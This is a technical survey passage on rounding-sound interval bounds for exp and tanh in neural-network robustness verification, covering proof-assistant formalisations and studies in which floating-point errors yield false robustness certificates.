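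Rump proved that the bounds for exp have a relative error below 2.07 eps for inputs of −666 or more, where eps is 2.22 × 10⁻¹⁶. For the other functions, tests on billions of inputs gave errors of up to about 3 eps, with a maximum of 2.39 eps for tanh. These figures describe how narrow the bounds are, so if some untested input gave 4 eps, the interval would be wider than expected but would still contain the true value.

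The two bounds for each endpoint are so much closer together than neighboring binary32 numbers that rounding them outward nearly always gives the narrowest binary32 interval. It fails only if a binary32 number lies between the two bounds for one endpoint. If we treat the digits as random, this should happen for fewer than about one result in 40 million.

### Polynomial bounds for tanh and the sigmoid

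A verifier can also replace the activation f with a polynomial P that differs from f by at most ε throughout [a, b]. Then f stays between the minimum of P minus ε and the maximum of P plus ε on that interval.

*Reducing Overestimation in Interval Neural Networks Using Certified Polynomial Approximations and Partitioning* (Reyna-Cruz, Ruiz-Rohena and colleagues, 2026), a paper on networks for clinical use, applies this to tanh and the sigmoid on [−2, 2]. It uses the program Sollya to find degree-5 polynomials, first for the whole interval and then for three pieces of it.

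| Function | Real range | One polynomial | Three polynomials |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | ±0.964 | ±4.306 | ±1.378 |
| Sigmoid | 0.119 to 0.881 | −0.189 to 1.189 | 0.066 to 0.934 |

Splitting the interval makes the bounds much tighter, but those for tanh still go well past 1. The likely cause is the interval evaluation of the polynomial, where x occurs in several terms and each term is bounded separately, as if x could have a different value in each. The approximation error is below 0.0004 on each of the three pieces, so it can't be the cause.

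Using monotonicity would remove nearly all of this excess. Because tanh is increasing, P(−2) − ε and P(2) + ε bound it on [−2, 2], and with ε below 0.0004 these bounds would be about ±0.9645. The verifier would then evaluate the polynomials only at single points, where the width of their interval results is not a problem. The splitting is more useful for functions such as SiLU, whose extremes can lie inside the interval.

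Reyna-Cruz and colleagues leave the propagation of rounding errors out of scope, so their bounds apply to exact arithmetic. A program would also have to bound the errors in evaluating P or use outward rounding throughout. Reyna-Cruz and colleagues take ε from Sollya's dirtyinfnorm command, which they describe as certified, but that command returns a numerical estimate of the largest error. Sollya's supnorm command returns a proven bound.

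### Grades of tightness in IEEE 1788

The interval standard IEEE 1788 gives names to these differences in width. IEEE (2016), in a draft of the simplified version P1788.1, defines three grades for an interval operation:

- *valid*: the output contains every exact result;
- *accurate*: the output is valid and no wider than a specified, slightly enlarged interval;
- *tightest*: the output is the narrowest representable interval that contains every exact result.

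The limit for an "accurate" interval is found by moving both ends of the input outward by one floating-point number, taking the tightest output for that wider input, and moving the ends of that output outward by one more number. The draft uses 64-bit numbers, but the same definition works in binary32. For tanh on [−0.25, 0.25], the tightest upper limit is 16,436,214/2^26. Moving the input from 0.25 to the next binary32 number raises the true value to about 16,436,215.09/2^26, which rounds up to 16,436,216/2^26. Moving the output outward by one number then gives 16,436,217/2^26, so an accurate interval for this input can extend up to three numbers beyond the tightest one at each end.

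MPFR's directed results meet the highest grade. Arb's thin balls, rounded outward, almost always meet it too. At 200 bits, the exceptions for tanh are endpoints within about 10⁻³⁰ of zero, where tanh x is almost exactly x, and endpoints so large that the ball reaches 1. The single wide ball, from −0.404 to 0.284, meets only the lowest grade, valid. In the worst case, the same is true of an interval from musl's tanhf after the five outward steps that its error bound requires. The endpoint box misses part of the real range, so it isn't even valid.

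Any of the draft's three grades is enough for soundness. The draft requires the tightest grade for basic arithmetic. For exp and tanh, it requires only "valid" and recommends "accurate", because correct rounding might be hard to achieve for some functions at some inputs. Implementers must document which grade each operation reaches and for which inputs, so a verifier's author can find out how much a library may widen the bounds.

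## Bounds for exp and tanh checked by a proof assistant

Johansson worked out Arb's error bounds largely by hand, and an error in such a proof can go unnoticed. In a proof assistant, such as Lean or Coq, people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The rest of the system can use any method to search for proofs, because the kernel rejects incorrect ones. Users still have to trust the kernel and check that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove.

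Lean's mathematical library defines exp and tanh as exact functions on the real numbers. A theorem that −c ≤ tanh x ≤ c for every x from −0.25 to 0.25 therefore bounds the exact values of tanh, regardless of what a processor computes.

### A bound for tanh as a theorem

Take c = 16,436,214/2^26, the tightest binary32 upper limit on this interval. A proof could run as follows:

1. Since tanh is increasing and tanh(−x) = −tanh x, it is enough to show that tanh(0.25) ≤ c.
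2. For t = tanh x we have e^(2x) = (1 + t)/(1 − t), and the right-hand side grows with t. The claim is therefore the same as exp(½) ≤ (1 + c)/(1 − c) = 41,772,539/25,336,325, or about 1.648721312.
3. The first eight terms of the series 1 + ½ + (½)²/2! + … add up to about 1.648721168. The later terms shrink by a factor of at least 18 each time, so together they add less than 1.03 × 10⁻⁷.
4. So exp(½) is below 1.648721272, which is less than the fraction in step 2.

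In the formal version all these numbers are fractions, so the kernel needs only integer arithmetic for the last comparison. No such proof exists for 16,436,213/2^26, the value that a correctly rounded tanh returns, because step 2 would require exp(½) to be at most 1.648721260, but it is about 1.648721271.

### TorchLean's rules for exp and tanh

TorchLean has one proved rule per operation, which avoids the need to write a proof like this for every neuron. In TorchLean's *Quantized interval arithmetic*, the rule for exp on [a, b] rounds exp(a) down and exp(b) up, both to values in a chosen number format. By the soundness theorem, the resulting interval contains exp(x) for every x in [a, b].

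This is endpoint evaluation with the missing rounding step added, but it is a rule about real numbers. Lean can be used to prove facts about exp(a) without being able to compute its digits. To get a numerical lower bound, a program still has to find a number provably at or below exp(a), for example with a series or by calling the Arb oracle.

For tanh, the same module returns [−1, 1] on every input interval. According to the documentation, this bound holds everywhere and is often sufficient for verification, though tighter rules based on monotonicity could be added. The table shows how much wider the bound is than the actual range.

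| Input interval | Real range of tanh, about | [−1, 1] is wider by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| [−0.25, 0.25] | −0.2449 to 0.2449 | 4.1 |
| [1.0, 1.6] | 0.7616 to 0.9217 | 12.5 |
| [0.24, 0.25] | 0.2355 to 0.2449 | 212 |

The width is a smaller problem than the box's independence from the input. If the last hidden layer of a classifier consists of tanh neurons, the output layer receives the same box for every image. The rule is sound, but interval bounds can then prove robustness only if one class scores higher than all the others everywhere in the box, which means the network assigns that class to every image.

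The module's other rules are enough to give tight bounds on tanh, because tanh x = 1 − 2/(exp(2x) + 1). On [−0.25, 0.25], the denominator lies between 1.607 and 2.649. The division rule bounds only the absolute value of a quotient. If it divides the largest numerator, 2, by the smallest denominator, 1.607, the quotient lies in [−1.245, 1.245] and tanh x in [−0.245, 2.245]. The lower limit is the best possible, and applying the formula to −x gives the matching upper limit of 0.245.

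In the FP32 model, TorchLean's enclosure of tanh extends half an ulp either side of the rounded value. For tanh(0.25), it runs from 16,436,212.5/2^26 to 16,436,213.5/2^26 and contains the true value, 16,436,213.21/2^26. Taking the upper limit at 0.25 and the lower limit at −0.25 gives an enclosure of tanh over [−0.25, 0.25] that is about 4 × 10⁻⁹ too wide at each end.

### What Lean proves and what it assumes

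For basic arithmetic, TorchLean has theorems about executable code. *Soundness of IEEE32Exec.Interval32.add / sub / neg* proves that, for intervals with finite binary32 endpoints, outward-rounded addition and subtraction in the bit-level model produce intervals that contain every real sum and difference. According to the documentation, no theorem links the model to a particular CPU or GPU.

A deployed network runs on such hardware, and TorchLean states the link between the runtime and its formal model as an explicit hypothesis, so anyone who cites a theorem can see that it depends on this assumption. George and colleagues give the example RuntimeFloat32MatchesIEEE32Exec, which assumes that the runtime's addition and multiplication agree with the model when all values are finite, and that its ReLU always agrees. In TorchLean's *BugZoo*, a short theorem uses this kind of assumption to replace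 runtime addition with the model's addition.

The printed example has no clause for exp or tanh. Even if someone established that it holds for a given processor, that would not show how far the machine's tanhf is from the true value. George and colleagues likewise test GPU code against the specification and, where they have not proved that the two agree, record the agreement as an assumption.

To carry a result about exact arithmetic over to rounded arithmetic, TorchLean's *Float32 Soundness* uses a margin. Suppose that the exact output stays above a threshold by more than δ, and that the FP32 output differs from it by at most ε. If ε is less than δ, the FP32 output also stays above the threshold. The guide lists an error theorem for a small tanh network, but its theorem that widens a verifier's box to cover the rounded network is for two-layer ReLU networks. (TorchLean also formalises the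 computed-range intervals of Hwang and colleagues, in TorchLean's *Floating-point interval approximation proofs*.)

George and colleagues describe Lean's built-in floating-point types as opaque, which means that the kernel can't reason about their results. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Floating-Point Numbers*, these types have since gained a logical model that covers addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root. Lean's developers test the model against the hardware on every supported platform. Exp and tanh are still opaque, and compiled Lean code computes them by calling the C functions expf and tanhf.

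Lean can still prove statements about these functions with a command called native_decide, which runs compiled code and accepts the answer. Each use adds an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so that readers can see which proofs rely on compiled code. But at an input near 32.56, the GNU library's expf once returned different results on two Intel processors. native_decide could therefore prove on one processor that exp of this input equals a certain number, and on the other that it doesn't. A project that combined the two theorems would contain a contradiction, from which Lean can prove anything.

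### The benchmark replay

George and colleagues tried TorchLean on 30 handwritten-digit robustness problems in the VNN-COMP competition format. CROWN, in the table, bounds neurons by linear functions, much as DeepPoly does, and α-CROWN also optimises the slopes of those functions.

| Program | Method | Problems proved safe | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Interval bound propagation | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
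| Lean | CROWN | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| Lean | CROWN with slope parameters | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
| External, CPU | α-CROWN | 13 of 30 | 8.39 s |
| External, GPU | α-CROWN | 13 of 30 | 7.67 s |

They call the Lean rows checked and "Lean-verified", and they accept a GPU result only once the Lean checker has replayed it. But the checker replayed the results in what they call "fast runtime Float", and Lean's Float is the ordinary 64-bit type, which rounds to nearest. The six safe verdicts therefore mean that a program written in Lean computed bounds without outward rounding and found that they satisfied the required inequality. The replay did not prove a theorem about the networks, because Lean's kernel could not reason about Float arithmetic at all at the time.

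The paper's own definitions allow for this. "Proved" means that there is a Lean theorem, and "checked" means that a Lean program has validated some data or recomputed a step. TorchLean's *Verification* arranges such claims on a ladder with five rungs:

1. The file runs.
2. The graph of operations is well formed.
3. A checker accepts the result.
4. A theorem turns that acceptance into a statement about the network.
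5. A further argument connects the theorem to the arithmetic in use.

The replay reaches the third rung. "Lean-verified" suggests at least the fourth.

The six verdicts are probably still right. Rounding errors in double precision are tiny and could change a verdict only if a bound came extremely close to the threshold. George and colleagues don't report the margins, so readers can't rule this out. The benchmark's networks use ReLU, so errors in exp and tanh don't affect these verdicts. For a network with exp, the same kind of replay would evaluate exp at the endpoints in double precision, because the appendix's rule applies exp to both ends of a box and its sample code stores those ends as Float.

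Speed is a likely reason for using runtime floats. In an experiment on neural controllers, one stage took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds in Lean's bit-level model of binary32.

The project's current description, TorchLean's *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, is more carefully worded. It says that a successful check shows only that the checker accepted the certificate. A guarantee about the network also requires the checker's soundness theorem, with the theorem's hypotheses satisfied, and a Lean proof requires kernel-checked evidence that the checker accepted the certificate.

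TorchLean's floating-point code now comes from a separate library called FloatLib, which supplies number formats, rounding proofs and intervals for single numbers. In TorchLean's earlier description, written for Lean 4.32, this code was part of the main repository. Users can train a model on a CPU in FloatLib's binary32 arithmetic or in Lean's native Float32.

FloatLib's roundoff command analyses an operator's Lean definition and proves a bound on the rounding error in its result, for any IEEE format the user chooses. TorchLean now has a bound on the rounding error of online softmax, the step-by-step softmax used in fast attention code. The proofs don't cover GPU calculations, which go through PyTorch's C++ library. It is unclear from the description whether FloatLib has a tighter interval for tanh than [−1, 1].

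### CoqInterval's exponential

CoqInterval is a library for the proof assistant Coq (since renamed Rocq) that automatically proves bounds on expressions with real numbers. Faissole, Geneau de Lamarlière and Melquiond (2024), in *End-To-End Formal Verification of a Fast and Accurate Floating-Point Approximation*, gave it a new double-precision exponential that runs inside Coq and needs no outside oracle. For x = 1 it works like this:

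1. Find the integer k nearest to 64x/ln 2. Here 64/ln 2 is about 92.33, so k is 92.
2. Subtract k · ln 2/64 from x, which leaves t = 0.003600928. For any input, t is at most about 0.0054 in size.
3. Evaluate a polynomial of degree 5 that approximates e^t − 1. The result is y = 0.003607419.
4. Split k as 64 + 28 and look up 2^(28/64) = 1.354255547 in a table of 64 values. Call the stored value p.
5. Compute p + (py − d) and p + (py + d), where d is a fixed allowance for error of about 1.14 × 2^−57.
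6. Double both results, because k contains 64 once, then move the lower one down and the upper one up by one floating-point number.

The product 2 × 1.354255547 × 1.003607419 is 2.71828183, which matches e to eight decimal places. Inputs above about 709.78 get fixed bounds with +inf as the upper limit, and inputs below about −745.13 get fixed bounds with 0 as the lower limit.

The code depends on rounding in ways that look like mistakes. To find k, it adds 1.5 × 2^52 and then subtracts it. In double precision, the addition rounds to a whole number, whereas in exact arithmetic the two operations would cancel out. Removing them would break the function.

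The proof has to bound the difference between e^t and the computed 1 + y, including the rounding errors in evaluating the polynomial. CoqInterval can find such bounds automatically, but Faissole and colleagues had to improve the tool twice before the bound was small enough.

| Method | Proven bound on the difference |
|---|---|
| Plain interval arithmetic | 10⁻² |
| Polynomial enclosures | 24 × 2^−62 |
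| Polynomial enclosures with tighter rounding bounds | 11 × 2^−62 |

Plain interval arithmetic fails because it treats 1 + y and e^t as if they could vary independently, which is also why its bound for 1.1h − h is too loose. A polynomial enclosure instead represents each side as a polynomial in t plus a small interval for the error, so the two polynomials mostly cancel. The last improvement was to bound each rounding error by half an ulp. The older bound, a fixed fraction of the number's size, is up to twice as large as necessary for numbers just below a power of two. With both changes, Coq checks the bound in a tenth of a second.

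The allowance d covers the errors in the polynomial, in the reduction to t and in the product py. The two remaining errors, in the table entry and the last addition, are at most 2^−53 each. Their sum is at most 2^−52, which is the gap between consecutive double-precision numbers from 1 to 2, so moving each limit outward by one number covers them. The final theorem is that for every finite input x, exp x lies between the two results. The specification and its proof take about 600 lines of Coq, not counting improvements to the general tools.

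Faissole and colleagues timed the function on a deliberately inefficient proof that needed about 6.7 million interval evaluations. The old version of CoqInterval took about 160 seconds and the new one took less than 8. The new version therefore performs nearly a million evaluations per second, which is still about a hundred times slower than good code running directly on the processor.

The two limits are usually at most two double-precision ulps apart, but they are three apart for about one input in 60. This extra width almost never matters after outward rounding to binary32. If the code is used as an ordinary function that returns a single number, about 20 per cent of its results are one floating-point number away from the correctly rounded one, compared with about 1 in 100,000 for the GNU library. Unlike the GNU library, however, the verified code comes with a proof that its limits enclose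 the true value.

Coq performs the additions and multiplications on the processor's floating-point unit and relies on axioms that describe IEEE 754 arithmetic. Users therefore have to trust the hardware's basic operations, but not a math library. Faissole and colleagues expect their method to work for the logarithm and arctangent, but don't discuss tanh. A user could bound tanh by applying interval arithmetic to 1 − 2/(exp(2x) + 1), where x occurs only once. Very close to zero, the subtraction cancels most of the digits, so the simpler bound |tanh x| ≤ |x| is better.

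### LeanCert and Irving's interval library

Lean has similar tools. LeanCert proves inequalities between real expressions, such as exp(1) < 3, or exp(x) · cos(x) ≤ 3 for every x from 0 to 1. An untrusted search produces a certificate, a piece of data from which the bound follows. A checking program then tests the certificate, and a proved theorem guarantees that the inequality holds if the test succeeds. A bad certificate makes the proof fail, so errors in the search can't lead to a false theorem.

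The functions listed in LeanCert's description include exp, log, sin and atanh, but not tanh. The inequality exp(½) ≤ 41,772,539/25,336,325 from the proof above has the right form for LeanCert, and a user who has proved an interval rule for tanh can register it. If a search fails, the inequality may still be true, because some bounds need more terms of a series or a finer division of the interval.

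Users can choose what a LeanCert theorem depends on. By default, LeanCert runs the checker as compiled code through native_decide, which is fast but requires the user to trust Lean's compiler and runtime as well. In kernel mode, Lean's kernel evaluates the checker, which can be much slower. Both modes calculate with fractions or other exact representations, so the axiom used in the default mode doesn't depend on the local expf, whereas it would for a direct statement about Float32.

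Irving (2024), in *Verified software floating point*, announced a Lean library that uses the more traditional approach of intervals with floating-point endpoints. Because Lean's built-in floats had no logical model, Irving wrote a new format in software, with 64 bits for the significand and 64 for the exponent. According to *Conservative interval arithmetic in Lean*, all the library's arithmetic rounds conservatively up or down, and Lean theorems show that the interval each operation returns contains the exact real result. The library covers basic arithmetic, exp, log and powers. It computes exp by summing a power series, and a user can build tanh from exp.

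These theorems are about the Lean functions themselves, so anyone who computes a bound with the compiled library also relies on Lean's compiler and the processor's integer arithmetic, but not on floating-point hardware or a math library. After an overflow, both endpoints of an interval can be NaN, and Irving defines such an interval as the set of all real numbers. In a verifier that follows this definition, an overflow can't count as a proof, because the resulting interval doesn't rule out any output.

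## When rounding errors produce wrong robustness verdicts

In a shallow network with ordinary weights, rounding errors of about 10⁻⁸ in tanh can't change the verdict if the verifier finds that the correct class wins by at least 0.1 over the whole input box. Suppose 1,000 tanh neurons feed the output layer, each with a weight of magnitude at most 1 in the difference between two scores. A correctly rounded binary32 tanh is off by at most 2^−25, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸, so all the neurons together can shift the bound on that difference by at most 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is far less than the 0.1 margin.

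This argument requires the rounding error to be smaller than the margin, the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds a rival's. It fails if the weights enlarge the error enough or if the margin is close to zero.

### A verdict that depends on one binary32 number

Take a network with one input x in [−0.5, 0.5] and one hidden neuron h = tanh x. The rival class's score is h − 15,506,078/2^25, and the correct class's score is always 2^−26. The verifier computes tanh in binary32 as 1 − 2/(exp(2x) + 1), which gives 15,506,078/2^25 at x = 0.5. Its upper bound on the rival class's score is therefore 0, which is below the correct class's score, so it reports a proof of robustness.

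The true value of tanh(0.5) is 15,506,078.73/2^25, and the deployed network, whose tanh is correctly rounded, computes it as 15,506,079/2^25. With either value, the rival class scores higher at x = 0.5, so the verdict is wrong for both the exact network and the deployed one.

A user who distrusts tiny margins might still accept a wrong verdict, because multiplying every weight and constant in the output layer by 2^25 raises the margin from 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.5 without changing any classification.

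| Output layer | Correct score | Verifier's upper limit for the rival | Rival's exact score at 0.5 | Rival's computed score at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Multiplied by 2^25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.73 | 1 |

Raising the upper bound for tanh to the next binary32 number raises the rival's upper bound in the second row to 1, so the verifier correctly returns "unknown".

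Of the roughly 2.1 billion binary32 inputs in the interval, only 0.5 is misclassified. Random testing would almost certainly miss it, but any attack that tries the interval's endpoints would find it.

### How an error grows from layer to layer

In a deep network, many ordinary weights can have the same effect as one very large weight. Let e be the furthest that any computed limit in a layer lies inside the limit that exact interval arithmetic would give. The next affine step can multiply e by up to R, the largest sum of absolute weights into one neuron. The slope of tanh is never more than 1, so tanh does not enlarge the error, but rounding its result adds up to 2^−25. After the next layer, the error is therefore at most

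R · e + 2^−25,

if the affine steps themselves are exact. With R = 10 this bound is 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ after three layers and 0.03 after seven.

Exp can itself enlarge an absolute error in its input. Raising the input by δ multiplies the output by e^δ, so a small absolute error in the input becomes a relative error of about the same size in the output. At x = 20, changing the input by half a binary32 gap changes exp(x) by about 463. *A Framework for Semi-Automatic Precision and Accuracy Analysis* (2020) uses relationships of this kind to bound rounding errors in networks with tanh and exp. On a small control network with two tanh activations, its tool computed an absolute error bound in a fraction of a second, but could not give a relative bound because the output interval contained zero.

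*Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* (2025) tracks relative errors similarly, with a separate term for the inexact evaluation of each activation. In this analysis, tanh multiplies a relative error in its input by 2x/sinh(2x), which is close to 1 near zero and about 0.15 at x = 2, so saturated neurons pass on little of their input's relative error.

The weights that enlarge rounding errors also widen the intervals. With R = 10, an input radius of 0.01 can become a radius of 1 before the second tanh layer. Interval bound propagation would then usually fail to prove anything long before rounding mattered. A wrong verdict is more likely when the verifier's bounds are nearly exact, because they leave almost no margin for rounding error.

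### Robustness claims refuted near the decision boundary

Complete verifiers have such nearly exact bounds. Jia and Rinard (2020) tested one of them, MIPVerify, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. MIPVerify turns robustness into an optimisation problem for the Gurobi solver. The tests used two small ReLU networks trained to resist attacks, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for CIFAR-10 images. The networks ran in binary32, while Gurobi works in double precision.

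If a continuous network is robust at some input and does not give every input the same class, then it has inputs at which the smallest margin within the permitted radius is positive but arbitrarily close to zero. Jia and Rinard looked for such inputs by darkening images until MIPVerify could only just prove them robust. They then applied the worst permitted change to each image and searched tiny variations of the result for one that the running network classified differently.

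They did this for 32 images from each dataset and five ways of computing the network's convolutions, for a total of 320 cases. The search refuted the verifier's claim in 82 of them.

| How the network computes convolutions | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch's default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, cuDNN's implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
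| GPU, Winograd's method | 7 | 25 |

Winograd's method is faster than the others but less accurate. Running the network with this method was enough to refute 32 of the 64 robustness claims, so at least half of the claims were false for at least one way of running the network.

The final search succeeded in all 35 cases where the computed margin was below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ at the start. In 18 of these, the margin was already negative, so rounding had changed the class before the final search began. The search also succeeded in 47 cases with larger margins, up to 3.2 × 10⁻⁴.

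Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, an incomplete verifier with looser bounds. It proved 29 of the 32 original digits robust, but none of the darkened ones. For these networks, its bounds were loose enough to prevent false claims.

They warn against treating such looseness as a guarantee, and against rules of thumb such as verifying robustness at a radius of 0.1 and then claiming it only at 0.09999. TorchLean's *BugZoo* cites their paper as the key warning behind its explicit assumption about runtime arithmetic.

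### False certificates for unaltered images

Darkened images are a special case, because the search chose them for their small margins. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) left the test images unchanged and chose the radius instead. For each image, they found a nearby input that the network classified differently, then used a verifier to try to prove robustness at exactly that distance, which should always fail if the verifier is sound.

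A verifier based on Gurobi wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images for a digit classifier with 100 hidden neurons. The verifier β-CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images for a network with a single hidden neuron.

Some of these refutations may be spurious, because Jin and colleagues computed distance in floating point, and an input that seemed to lie within the radius could be slightly outside it. For linear classifiers they also ran a stricter test that used a rigorous upper bound on the distance, and the highest success rate on digits fell from 23.24 per cent to 0.16 per cent. They did not run the stricter test on neural networks.

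Subtracting a small fixed amount from every certified radius would not make the radii sound, because the rounding error can grow with the number of inputs. In one linear example with input values of about 3 billion, the error in the radius grew to around 1,000. Computing the radius with outward-rounded intervals reduced the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero.

### Murray's corrected certifier

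A certifier can also avoid rounding in its own arithmetic by calculating with exact fractions. Murray tested such a program, whose correctness Tobler and colleagues had formally proved for networks that run in exact arithmetic. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, a bound on how fast the margin can change as the input moves. If m(x) is the margin at an image x, the image is robust within distance ε whenever

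m(x) > L · ε.

The constant L holds for the whole network and usually overestimates its sensitivity, but the excess does not always cover the network's rounding errors. Murray found counterexamples for all three binary32 networks tested. Their radii lay between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, whereas the standard radii for these networks are 0.141 to 0.3. In 16-bit arithmetic, the radii of the counterexamples rose to between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³.

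Murray then searched at the standard radii for refutations among ordinary images, whose pixels take one of 256 values, and found none for the naturally trained networks. The search could have missed some, but the result supports the view that rounding rarely matters for such networks at useful radii. However, Murray and Szász et al. both show that someone who chooses a network's weights can build one that makes a verifier return a wrong verdict.

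Murray's corrected check subtracts two rounding allowances:

m̂(x) − L · ε − E_centre − E_ball > 0,

where m̂(x) is the margin that the network computes in floating point. The reasoning has three steps:

1. The exact margin at x is at least m̂(x) − E_centre.
2. Moving to any input x′ within distance ε lowers the exact margin by at most L · ε.
3. The computed margin at x′ is below the exact one by at most E_ball.

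A floating-point network has no single Lipschitz constant, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

The allowances come from a recurrence much like the one for tanh above. If D bounds the distance between a layer's exact and computed outputs, then αD + β bounds that distance for the next layer. In binary32, α is only slightly larger than the weight matrix's spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The new rounding error, β, grows with the size of the values in the layer. Murray also checks that no operation overflows, because the error bounds don't apply if one does.

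These allowances cover the worst case. Before deployment, a developer can get smaller allowances that are still sound by running the same network in double precision and measuring how far the binary32 values differ. The table shows the share of test inputs certified and the time per input on a laptop processor.

| Network | Ignoring the network's rounding | Worst-case allowances | With measurements | Time, worst-case / measured |
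|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% | 2.0 / 5.3 ms |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% | 3.8 / 9.0 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% | 5.7 / 14.3 ms |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% | 4.1 / 13.9 ms |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% | 3.5 / 8.0 ms |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% | 7.7 / 16.4 ms |

Each network's spectral norms must also be calculated once, which took between 5.5 and 192 seconds. For CIFAR-10 it took 19.5 seconds, compared with tens of hours using exact fractions.

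The loss is large for CIFAR-10 but small for 62-class EMNIST, even though the two networks have the same architecture. The difference comes from the images, because CIFAR-10 images contain more and larger values relative to the permitted change. On average, the allowance for rounding is 1.09 times the allowance for moving the input on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.08 times on EMNIST. The actual rounding errors on CIFAR-10 are small and may be negligible for the network, but the proof has to use a worst-case bound on them, which is large.

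GPUPoly loses more verifications to rounding on most of these networks. In single precision, it verified 90.46 per cent of the correctly classified MNIST images, but at most 0.02 per cent of those in each of the other four image sets. Its search region was smaller than Murray's, which should have made the task easier. GPUPoly adds an allowance for rounding in every product, and these allowances accumulate with the network's depth and width, whereas Murray subtracts a single allowance from each margin.

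With double-precision networks, the corrected check certified the same number of inputs as the original. With 16-bit networks, it certified none because the allowances were too large. Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier itself is an unverified Python program. The certifier rejected every false certificate the searches had found.

### The order of addition

An exact certifier proves a property of one mathematical function, but the deployed network may compute several, depending on the order in which it adds terms. In double precision with rounding to nearest, evaluating 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right gives 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. In binary32, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 likewise gives 0.

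A verifier that uses the second order with outward rounding gets the interval [1, 1], which contains only the exact sum, because every step is exact. A network that adds the terms in the first order returns 0, which is outside the interval. Szász and colleagues prove that such cases exist in every IEEE 754 format and rounding mode if the network may add the terms in any order. A correct bound on the network's output in exact arithmetic may therefore not contain the deployed network's output.

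For these three terms, the verifier could use the first order instead and round outward at each step, which gives [0, 2] and contains both results. But there is no simple rule for choosing a safe order. Adding the largest terms first can fail. For 2^53 − 1, 3 and 2, it gives exactly 2^53 + 4, with no rounding to widen the interval, but a network that rounds down and adds the 2 before the 3 returns 2^53 + 2. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the smallest or largest result is NP-hard, which would make an efficient general method unlikely.

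The user of a network often does not know the order of its floating-point operations. The order can depend on the processor, the software library and the batch size, and it can change from one run to the next on parallel hardware. GPUPoly's extra step for each term accounts for some reorderings, but not all.

Murray widens each result by an error bound that holds for the whole sum in any order of addition, so there is no need to search for the worst order. For the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, this bound is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ times the sum of the products' absolute values. The formal proof in Rocq covers only left-to-right addition, although the underlying bound is more general. Neither the proof nor the bound covers convolution methods such as Winograd's, which do more than reorder the sum.

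### Borderline cases in the verification competition

Differences between implementations also make it hard to tell which verifier is right. In VNN-COMP, a tool that rejects a property must supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the property's limits by no more than a small tolerance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that one tool could therefore prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct.

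In 2026 the organisers required every counterexample to lie exactly within the input limits, and they ran each one on a CPU with a fixed software version. A tool still received full points if its counterexample's output missed the required limits by no more than 10⁻⁴, but the organisers did not count that counterexample against a tool that had proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that inputs very close to the boundary can still change class depending on how the network is executed.

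The tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is thousands of times larger than a typical rounding error in one binary32 tanh, and larger than many of the margins at which Jia and Rinard refuted MIPVerify. The competition penalises a false proof only if some tool supplies a counterexample that is valid without any tolerance, so errors of this size can easily go unnoticed.

### Evidence about tanh and exp

Jia and Rinard, Jin and colleagues, and Murray report wrong verdicts only for linear or ReLU networks. Szász and colleagues use only sums in their proofs and ReLU in their experiments. Murray's corrected theory does not cover tanh, but Murray expects tanh to add one error term to the bound for each layer.

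Verifiers have also made false claims on benchmarks that include transcendental functions. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) contains 26 networks with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activations and 206 known counterexamples that ordinary attacks do not find. It exposed false proofs by α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, which Zhou and colleagues describe as bugs in the verifiers. The version in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) uses only ReLU.

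In the 2023 competition, Marabou returned "verified" for every property in a benchmark of vision transformers, which are image networks that contain softmax and therefore exp. The result later proved unsound, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to problems with an external solver.

No one appears to have traced a published wrong verdict to endpoint evaluation of tanh or exp alone. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because the cause would be hard to isolate. Many verifiers also round their sums to nearest, and the error in a sum of hundreds of terms can easily exceed an error in one tanh of half the gap between adjacent floating-point numbers. A test could keep outward rounding for the sums, switch only tanh or exp between endpoint evaluation and a proven bound, and look for inputs near the decision boundary where the two verdicts differ.
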